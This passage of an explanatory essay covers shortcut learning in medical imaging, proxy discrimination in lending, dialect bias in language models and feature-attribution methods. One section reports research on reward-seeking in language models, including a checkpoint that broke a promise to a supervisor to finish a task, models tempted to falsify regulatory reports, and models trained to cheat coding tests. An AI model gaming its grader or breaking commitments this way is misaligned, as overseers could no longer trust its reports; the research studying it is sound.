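A disclosure is more likely to stay true after retraining if it holds across more of this range. "A higher income, stated and verified, raises the score" is true of every model in the lender's set. "The model relies on verified income" is false at w = 1, so a lender that published it would have to recheck it after each retraining. Nobody can search the whole set for a large network, but a developer can train the model ten times with different seeds and compare the results. If reliance on a feature varies widely among the ten, the developer has good reason not to reuse the old statement for the next version. Ten similar results are weaker evidence that the statement will still hold, because all ten runs share the same data and settings.

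### What networks found in X-rays

Some of the clearest early cases came from medical imaging, because researchers could compare hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network correctly identified which of these two sources a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. As Geirhos and colleagues note, one clue was a metal token that staff at a particular hospital placed on the scan.

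A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from the same two places, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana University. Ranking the held-out scans by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai scan above every National Institutes of Health scan, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network had probably learned something about pneumonia, since it scored higher than this ranking and did far better than chance on the Indiana scans. But "the model detects signs of pneumonia" would have been an incomplete account of how it reached 0.931.

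During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained detectors for the disease on public collections of chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that the positive and negative scans often came from different sources. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease. Their networks had an almost perfect AUC on held-out scans from the same collections, but it fell below 0.8 on scans from elsewhere. Attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contribute to an output, highlighted text markers near the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

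In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, which no X-ray could plausibly show. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, both modest but above chance. The networks probably relied on traces of the clinic, the machine and the patient's sex or race, all of which can correlate with diet. A score of 0.73 for early arthritis would not have raised suspicion, though a network might have reached it in the same way.

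These models all learned from labelled data, but many firms now start from a model that someone else trained on unlabelled data and adapt it to their own task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are widespread in such models too. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Because many products can be built on one such model, a firm may inherit a shortcut from data it has never seen.

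An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared the pixels that influenced a model with the pixels that people had marked as abnormal. Every model it examined was right for the wrong reasons in at least some cases, and those reasons differed between models. This variation fits underspecification, although differences in the models' designs could also explain it.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

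Developers usually train large language models further with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader (often another program) scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This requires no fixed labels, but it still reinforces features nobody chose, because anything that tends to accompany a high score becomes more common, even if the grader never checks for it.

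*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed this with multiple-choice arithmetic. One question was (36 + 22) × 6, with four possible answers and a hint that another person had suggested D. The grader rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in separate runs where the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, plus one run without hints. They then gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether its answer changed when they swapped one wrong hint for another.

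Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint runs, changing the hint had almost no effect. These results make sense if following the hint is easier for a small model than doing the sum. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right 50% of the time is a useful shortcut. A larger model that could already do the arithmetic would have less to gain from the hint.

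Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, such as agreeing with the hint, and let T be the average of s over the model's outputs. Let ω be the probability of an output after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

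The second term covers changes in how a given output scores on the trait. It is zero here because whether a given answer matches the hint does not change. The covariance is positive when training makes outputs with the trait more probable. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and one training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%. In the arithmetic experiment, the final totals from this calculation were within 0.033 of the measured change. The equation describes the effect of a training step but cannot be used to predict the rest of the run, so a developer still has to measure the trait.

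A tester can see and change a hint. It is harder to test for what researchers call reward-seeking, where a model has learned to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that does the task as intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model favours the grader or users by changing the information about the grader that the model acts on, which they call its beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing a loop in code and users preferred another, equally correct way. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy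 then writes loops in the style that the grader rewards in its own documents, the model favours the grader over users.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four coding tests. The researchers think that model had learned its role least well.

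They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoint to the late one. Preferences between the other parties changed much less.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by using it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, which tempted the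 model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred loop style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 checkpoints are not the product OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 findings, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

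Where the effect occurs, a stated criterion can fail for an unusual reason. Suppose a vendor trains a language model to rank CVs, using a grader that rewards attention to relevant experience. The statement "The model assesses relevant experience" may hold in every test the vendor runs. But if the model is producing whatever it predicts the grader will reward, its ranking could change when something in its instructions suggests a different grader. The ranking would then depend on information about the grader, which would not appear in any list of the data applicants supply.

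### How far better data, tests and models help

Many developers would reply that these faults come from small or careless projects, and that varied data, tests at outside sites and larger models will remove them. Some of the evidence supports this. In the arithmetic experiment, the model did not learn the shortcut when hints were right only 25% of the time, so data in which a shortcut fails often enough can stop a model from learning it. Design can also help. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the corner rule for stars and moons. In the study of anomaly detection, combining several flawed models reduced the reliance on shortcuts and improved the results.

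All but the last of these remedies require someone to know what the shortcut is. Collecting more data does not, but it works less well. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts persist in datasets that are orders of magnitude larger, because collecting more data in the same way repeats the same regularities. Adding sources can even create a shortcut. In the pneumonia study, recognising the hospital helped predict disease because the data combined two hospitals with very different disease rates. Zech and colleagues found that training on such a mixture improved results on new scans from the same mixture but not on scans from outside it.

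Giving each hospital the same share of sick patients would remove that clue. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can do harm even when groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because a model can do worse on a group whose cases are more complex for it to learn. A lender with equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants could still get a model that performs badly on the self-employed, because their incomes follow more complex patterns.

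Testing at an outside site is a stronger check than testing on held-out data, and it revealed problems in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 models, but it doesn't catch everything. In the pneumonia study, performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons, so a developer who had run only one of the other two might have seen no cause for concern. An outside test also can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well at the new site. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that relies on recognising those scanners will pass at every site. When a model fails, the lower score alone doesn't identify the feature responsible, since the new patients may differ in other ways.

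Larger models can learn more complex features, which should make the intended ones easier to learn, but they can also learn subtler shortcuts. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as models learn more about their own situation and as developers do more reinforcement learning. Their o3 results support the prediction about reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate the effect of model size because the checkpoints came from a single run.

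The standard remedy for a shortcut is more varied training, which adds cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. With reward-seeking, this may fail or even backfire. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards scores well in every new setting, so the added cases don't correct it. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simplified mathematical model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. This is because training reinforces reward-seeking in every setting, but reinforces a habit that is rewarded in only one of a hundred settings just in that one.

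Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning procedures and models. Such measurements could help settle whether varied training favours reward-seeking. For now, the negative result on Olmo 3 is a reason to treat the idea as a hypothesis to test in each model.

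Soubki and colleagues suggest that a developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward. The model then trains on r − λs, where r is the task score, s measures the unwanted trait and λ sets the penalty's strength. For the arithmetic model, s could be 1 whenever the answer follows a wrong hint. The developer can write that penalty only because it already knows about the hints and can tell which are wrong.

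## Can a developer truthfully say that a model ignores race or sex?

Perhaps the most common claim firms make about learned models is that they do not use some feature, as in "our model does not use race". This usually means that someone deleted the race column before training. The claim is then true of the model's inputs, but the remaining columns may still carry much of the same information.

Suppose a lender's past approval rates were 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and the groups are the same size. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone. There are two postcodes, and group A makes up 90% of the first and 10% of the second. If past approvals depended on group and not on postcode, the approval rate was 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58% in the first postcode and 42% in the second. The best prediction from postcode is therefore a score of 58 for everyone in the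 first and 42 for everyone in the second.

Group A's average score is 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 42 = 56.4, and group B's is 43.6. The model never receives anyone's group, yet 12.8 points of the original 20-point gap remain. More generally, if postcode matches group for a share p of people, (2p − 1)² of the gap remains, which is 64% when p is 0.9 and 16% when p is 0.7. But real files have many columns, and if a model can combine them to match group for 99% of people, 96% of the gap remains.

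The gap between the groups can be larger in the lender's decisions than in its scores. If the lender approves every applicant who scores above 50, it approves everyone in the first postcode and nobody in the second. Then 90% of group A and 10% of group B get loans, a gap of 80 points, compared with 20 in the past decisions.

This lender can truthfully say that group is not an input, and that changing an applicant's recorded group would therefore not change the score. But any model without a group column passes that test, whether or not its scores are related to group. To learn more, the lender has to look for proxies, which are features that carry information about another feature.

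### What counts as using a proxy

Correlation with a protected trait is too broad a test, because almost everything a lender might want to know correlates with race, sex or age to some degree. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) proposed a narrower test in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. They treat a model as a program that can be split into two parts. The first part computes an intermediate result X from the inputs, and the second computes the output from X and perhaps other inputs. The program makes "proxy use" of a trait Z if, in at least one such split, X is associated with Z and influences the output.

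They measure association as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z).

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Z, H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains after learning X, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that a random person's outcome changes when their value of X is replaced with another random person's. An auditor picks a threshold for each measure and reports every X that meets both thresholds.

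In the lender's case, postcode and group each carry one bit of uncertainty, and knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the association is 1 − 0.94/1.47 = 0.36. With the cut-off at 50, swapping postcodes between two random people changes the decision half the time, so the influence is 0.5. An auditor who had set the association threshold at 0.4 would not report postcode as a proxy, even though it matches group 90% of the time.

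Three imaginary banks show why the definition needs both conditions. One lends only in mostly white postcodes. Another lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly black one, so its choice of postcodes has no association with race. A third lends in the white postcodes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its offers have no overall association with race, so a comparison of approval rates would show no disparity. Datta and colleagues' definition covers only the first and third banks, because their programs contain a step that sorts applicants by race and affects who gets an offer.

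The association has to run in both directions, which is why the formula contains two conditional terms. Enough inputs taken together can predict almost any trait, so a one-way test would flag nearly every learned model.

To find proxy use, the researchers' algorithm computes the association and influence of every expression in the program and lists the expressions above both thresholds. A person then judges whether each use is acceptable. If one isn't, a repair step replaces part of the program with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

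The researchers tried this on records of about 48,000 people, treating an income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree first tested relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife". The repair left that test in place and replaced a test on education further down the tree, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status. A bank could truthfully say that it had weakened a proxy for gender in this model, but not that the model ignored gender.

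The method also has limits that its inventors set out. They proved that no definition based purely on which outputs a model gives for which inputs can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable:

- A model that relies on the trait directly has proxy use.
- Swapping an input for a perfect predictor of it doesn't remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the trait has no proxy use.

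They therefore based their definition on how the program is written, so two programs that give everyone the same output can get different verdicts. A dishonest developer could also rewrite a program to hide a proxy. The search can miss many weak proxies that together have a strong effect, which is a serious gap for models with thousands of inputs. In the worst case the number of expressions grows exponentially, and the researchers thought deep networks would need new techniques. Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same definition to private information.

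### When the target is the proxy

A search through a model's features can miss a proxy in the label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used model that hospitals used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The model predicted each patient's costs and treated them as a measure of how much care the patient needed. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* explains, Black patients had lower costs because they had poorer access to care, so the model underestimated their needs. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the study's estimate that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

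Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly ranks the first patient higher. Deleting race from the inputs would not correct this ranking, because the developer chose to predict cost and the first patient does cost more.

This is one of the few faults a developer can find without experimenting on the model, because the developer chose the label. The developer can confidently say that the model predicts future cost. The claim that it identifies the patients who most need care also depends on how cost relates to illness, and in this case that claim was wrong.

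Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that they had studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. They later developed a corrected version whose predictions were fairer and more accurate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now asks developers whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs, and calls the problem label bias when it is not. It also describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither has much to do with stroke, but both are more likely to appear in the records of people who see doctors often. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a deployed model will produce biased results.

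### Race in medical images

A developer can at least delete a race or sex column from a table, but an image has no such column. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

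The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, so a developer can't remove the information by cropping out one area.

None of this tests a model that diagnoses disease. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, came closer by probing a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays. The probe recovered race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The researchers warned that if such a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images.

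Glocker and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a control. On one collection of chest X-rays, a probe on a disease model predicted race with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. A network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and one with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Neither of these networks could have learned anything about race from X-rays, so success on this test is mainly evidence that X-rays contain the information, and only weak evidence that training for diagnosis taught the model to extract it. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* found a similar result in mammograms, where race was about equally predictable from breast-density models whether or not their training had included patients of different races.

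Some of the racial signal may come from how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work that found the patient's position during the X-ray to be a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological differences. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex well but not race, and that what success they had with race seemed to come from known confounders. Gichoya and colleagues had ruled out several such explanations for their own data, so the source of the signal is still disputed and may differ between types of scan.

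Whether diagnostic models rely on race is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared thousands of trained models and found that fairness gaps tended to be larger in models from which traits such as race were easier to recover. When the trait was race and the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. This is consistent with the models relying on race, but other differences between them could have affected both the fairness gap and how easily race could be recovered.

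Glocker and colleagues found that part of the difference in error rates came from the makeup of the test set. In one dataset, a model wrongly labeled 25% of sick Black patients as having no finding, against a target of 20%. After the researchers balanced the test set for race, age and disease rates, the figure fell to 21%. But a difference in detecting fluid around the lungs remained, and they could not rule out that race contributed to it.

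The largest recent comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no significant race difference in AUC at either. But AUC here measures only how well a model ranks patients within each group. If one group's scores were all five points higher, its AUC would stay the same, but more of its healthy members would get a positive result. False-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 scans, and in 54 at the other, with a median gap of 6. The pattern held even when the part of the model that processes images had random weights. A gap between groups is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to recognise race. The gap still matters to patients, though, and a developer that says its model "ignores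 race" may lead a hospital to expect none.

Some practical steps reduce the risk but don't settle whether a model ignores race. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs and tested their disease models at an outside hospital. The AUC for recovering race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for disease barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. The developer could report that reduction, but race could still be recovered at better than chance.

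### Dialect in language models

Researchers can test reliance more directly with text, by changing the proxy and watching the output. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They gave the texts to 12 versions of five language models and asked about the writers without mentioning race. They also ran the tests on unrelated tweets in each dialect, and the figures below pool both sets.

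In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the researchers specified that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Further tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the results.

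A developer that tested these models by asking about race openly would have missed this. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive associations among their strongest. Training on human feedback seems to have produced the difference between the openly expressed stereotypes and those triggered by dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of openly expressed stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of stereotypes triggered by dialect was about −1.1 in both. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice.

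When the paired texts have the same meaning, a different answer shows that the model relies on dialect, but not that it first infers the writer's race and then uses that inference. This distinction makes little practical difference to an applicant whose cover letter scores lower. A vendor could truthfully say that it never gives the model a candidate's race, but the applicant would learn nothing from that statement about the reason for the score.

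The trials were artificial, and the newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the percentages don't describe current products. Later work suggests that the underlying problem persists in newer models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred to continue African American English text in standard English. Editing the models' internal activations shifted this preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when a model compares two texts than when it rates each alone. A vendor could therefore miss bias in a hiring tool if it tests the model on one CV at a time and then sells it to rank candidates against each other.

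The bias may enter at several stages of training. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters that clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American text, leaving it at no more than 0.18% of documents in major datasets. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which score outputs in later training, often give such text lower scores. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) examines the question in housing, where people's dialect already affects how landlords treat them.

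### When a proxy has predictive value of its own

Firms often reply that a feature can correlate with a protected trait and still be a good reason for a decision. Datta and colleagues removed gender from a set of 125 Japanese credit applications and trained a decision tree on the remaining data. The tree first tested whether the applicant was jobless, which had a weak association with gender (0.02). But a person without a job may struggle to repay a loan whatever their sex, and the researchers accept that a lender might defend the test as a business necessity. A lender that had to drop every such feature would have little left to judge by, and it might approve loans that people could not afford.

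It is hard to show that a feature has predictive value apart from its correlation with group. In the postcode example, past approval rates were 58% in one postcode and 42% in the other. But the rate was 60% for group A and 40% for group B in both postcodes, so all of postcode's predictive value came from group. A lender can check for this by testing whether a feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. US courts have looked for a similar connection between a job requirement and competence in the job. Datta and colleagues recount that in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the company was found to have discriminated against Black employees by requiring a high-school diploma that had little to do with competence in the jobs concerned.

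Many features fall between these cases. Suppose that, for some good reason, approval rates within each group were 2 points higher in the first postcode than in the second. A model trained on postcode alone would learn a difference of 0.8 × 20 + 2 = 18 points between the postcodes, of which 16 come from group. To stop postcode from standing in for group, this lender would have to include group in the training data, even though it wanted to delete that column. The model would then learn 2 points for postcode and 20 for group, and the lender could score every applicant with the same value for group. The average gap between the groups would fall to 1.6 points.

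Even a feature that passes the test within groups may carry the effects of past discrimination. If lenders refused group B mortgages for decades, its members may have less wealth today, and wealth may predict repayment equally well in both groups. Using wealth would then make predictions more accurate but also prolong the disadvantage. Whether that is acceptable is a legal and moral question. A firm that defends a proxy as necessary has accepted that the model relies on it. The firm can argue that the feature is justified, but it should not also tell applicants that the model ignores the trait.

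### What a firm needs to know

A firm can check the claim "race is not an input" against a list of the model's inputs, which takes an afternoon for a table of data. It should check the values as well as the column names, since a "relationship status" column turned out to contain "husband" and "wife", which reveal sex. For text and images, the firm can make only a narrower claim, such as that it supplies no field recording sex. It can't say that the model receives no information about sex, because a CV may mention that its author captained a women's football team.

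To claim that a model ignores race or sex in any stronger sense, a firm needs to know:

- what the label records, and whether past decisions or unequal access shaped it
- the race or sex of enough test cases to compare scores, and errors at the actual cut-off, between groups
- which inputs or internal steps carry the trait, and whether changing them changes the output, though no finite set of such tests can prove that a change never matters

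Many firms don't hold data on race or sex. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about either, with exceptions that include home loans. Datta and colleagues suggest that an auditor can infer these traits from other data, and argue that this is justified because the purpose is to prevent misuse of the same information.

Inferred data can mislead, however. If the lender in the postcode example guessed each applicant's group from their postcode, it would measure a gap of 58 − 42 = 16 points, when the true gap is 12.8. If it guessed from surnames instead, with the same 90% accuracy and with errors unrelated to postcode, it would measure a gap of only 0.8 × 12.8 ≈ 10.2 points.

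The answer also depends on where the model is used. Postcode may match race closely in one city but hardly at all in another, so the same model can use postcode as a proxy for race in only one of them. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared fairness at the original hospital with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait. In five of them, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. A deployer therefore can't rely on the developer's test unless the people in that test resemble its own applicants or patients, and checking this requires the same data on race and sex.

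## Do feature-importance scores give the real reasons?

A lender whose model has 400 features can't test every combination of changes to find out why the model refused an applicant. Instead, it usually runs a feature-attribution method, which gives each feature a number for its share of that output. The lender's notice then lists the features with the largest shares. Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be accurate, so these numbers have to reflect what the model relied on.

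Calculating feature-importance scores involves choices that the model doesn't determine. A lender must choose a case to compare the applicant with, and a way to divide an effect that several features produce together. Two lenders can therefore give the same applicant different reasons for the same score without either making a mistake.

### How the methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the model near one case with a simpler model. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study of credit models by the non-profit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, describes the steps. The software creates cases similar to the applicant's, runs the credit model on them, and counts the closest ones most heavily. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model's weights are the feature-importance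 scores.

The scores depend on how much the software's test cases differ from the applicant. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk when someone uses more than 80% of their available credit, and the applicant uses 85%. If LIME creates only cases between 83% and 87%, credit use never affects the output and scores zero. If it creates cases between 70% and 100%, some fall below the threshold, and credit use gets a positive score.

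Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide what a team earns among its players. To apply them to a model, start from a baseline case, such as an average approved applicant, and switch the features to this applicant's values one at a time. Record how much the output changes when feature i switches, and average that change over every possible order of switching. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is

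φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the software fills in the rest. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

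Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so software approximates the values. The most popular package is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), and people often use its name for the values.

Integrated gradients is a related method for neural networks. It moves all the features from the baseline b to the applicant's values x together, in a straight line, and measures at each point how sensitive the output is to each feature. A feature's score is its average sensitivity along the line, multiplied by the distance it moved:

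IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt.

Integrated gradients scores also add up to the difference from the baseline, but they can divide it differently than Shapley values do. Suppose f = x1 · x2², with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Changing either feature from 0 to 1 has no effect unless the other is already 1, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Integrated gradients averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At a fraction t of the way along, the sensitivities to x1 and x2 are t² and 2t², which average ⅓ and ⅔. A lender that had to give one principal reason would name x2 under integrated gradients but have a tie under Shapley values.

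The baseline an applicant is compared with can matter more than the method. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands to 5 points for each year of credit history, and approves those who score at least 80. An applicant with an income of 40 and four years of history scores 60. Compared with someone on the approval line, who has an income of 45 and seven years of history, the applicant loses 5 points on income and 15 on history. Compared with someone who has an income of 80 and eight years of history, the applicant loses 40 on income and 20 on history. The main reason changes from short history to low income, although the model and the applicant are the same.

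According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with US banks, many lenders compare refused applicants with approved ones. Others compare them with everyone who applied, or with the highest score the model can give. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline near the approval line, because a notice should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. They point out that a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo allows such a baseline, but that its published illustration uses a much stronger profile. Their argument seems right, since an applicant who narrowly failed gains little from a comparison with someone who passed easily.

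### A feature and its exact copy

Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in the features outside S. This choice matters most when features carry the same information, as stated income and verified income do in the lender's training file.

Let x1 be how far an applicant's stated income falls below the average, in tens of thousands, and let x2 be the same shortfall in verified income. In the data, x2 always equals x1. The model's risk score is f = x1. One applicant has a shortfall of 1 on both features, and the baseline is 0 on both, so there is one point of risk to divide between them.

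The software can give the missing feature its baseline value regardless of the other feature, which breaks the correlation, or a value that fits the known feature, which preserves it. For example, if x2 is 1, the second method sets x1 to 1 as well.

| Features set to the applicant's values | Output if the software breaks the correlation | Output if it respects the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
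| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x1 and x2 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

If the calculation breaks the correlation, x1 adds 1 whether it switches first or second, and x2 never adds anything, so a notice based on these scores would cite stated income alone. If the calculation preserves the correlation, whichever feature switches first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½, and the notice would cite both incomes equally.

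The case for breaking the correlation is that the model does not use x2, the verified income. Changing it would not change the score, so a notice that cites it gives a reason the model did not rely on and may lead the applicant to dispute a correct record. FinRegLab reports that lenders whose models combine many decision trees often use a version of SHAP that breaks correlations, because research suggests it explains such models more accurately.

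Defenders of the other version object that this means running the model on applicants who could not exist. This is harmless when f = x1, but a complex model was not trained on such cases and may give strange outputs for them, which then affect the scores of real people. Taking the correlation into account also gives credit to features that carry the same information. This is how body mass index received some credit in Chen and colleagues' health-survey model without being an input. Chen and colleagues describe the choice as being true to the model or true to the data.

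It seems better for a refusal notice to be true to the model, because the applicant is entitled to know what the lender's system relied on. Scores of ½ and ½ may be more useful to an auditor looking for proxies, who could see a score of zero for a trait and miss that another column carries the same information.

Retraining makes the problem worse. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together along a straight line. They checked the work with 305 theorems in the proof checker Lean. In the lender's file, one training run may produce f = x1 and the next f = x2, with identical accuracy. A faithful ranking puts stated income first for one model and verified income first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong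 about one of the models. The lender can avoid both faults only by not ranking the two incomes against each other, which makes the ranking incomplete.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over many trained models. The averaged scores are more stable, but they describe the whole set of models. If the lender used only f = x1 to refuse someone, the average would still attribute about half of the decision to verified income.

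Lenders can often avoid the dispute by adding the scores of related features together. Both versions give the two incomes a total of 1, so a notice that lists "income" is correct under either. But that notice doesn't specify which income, a detail that would have helped the applicant who typed 40,000 instead of 60,000.

### What people wrongly infer from a score

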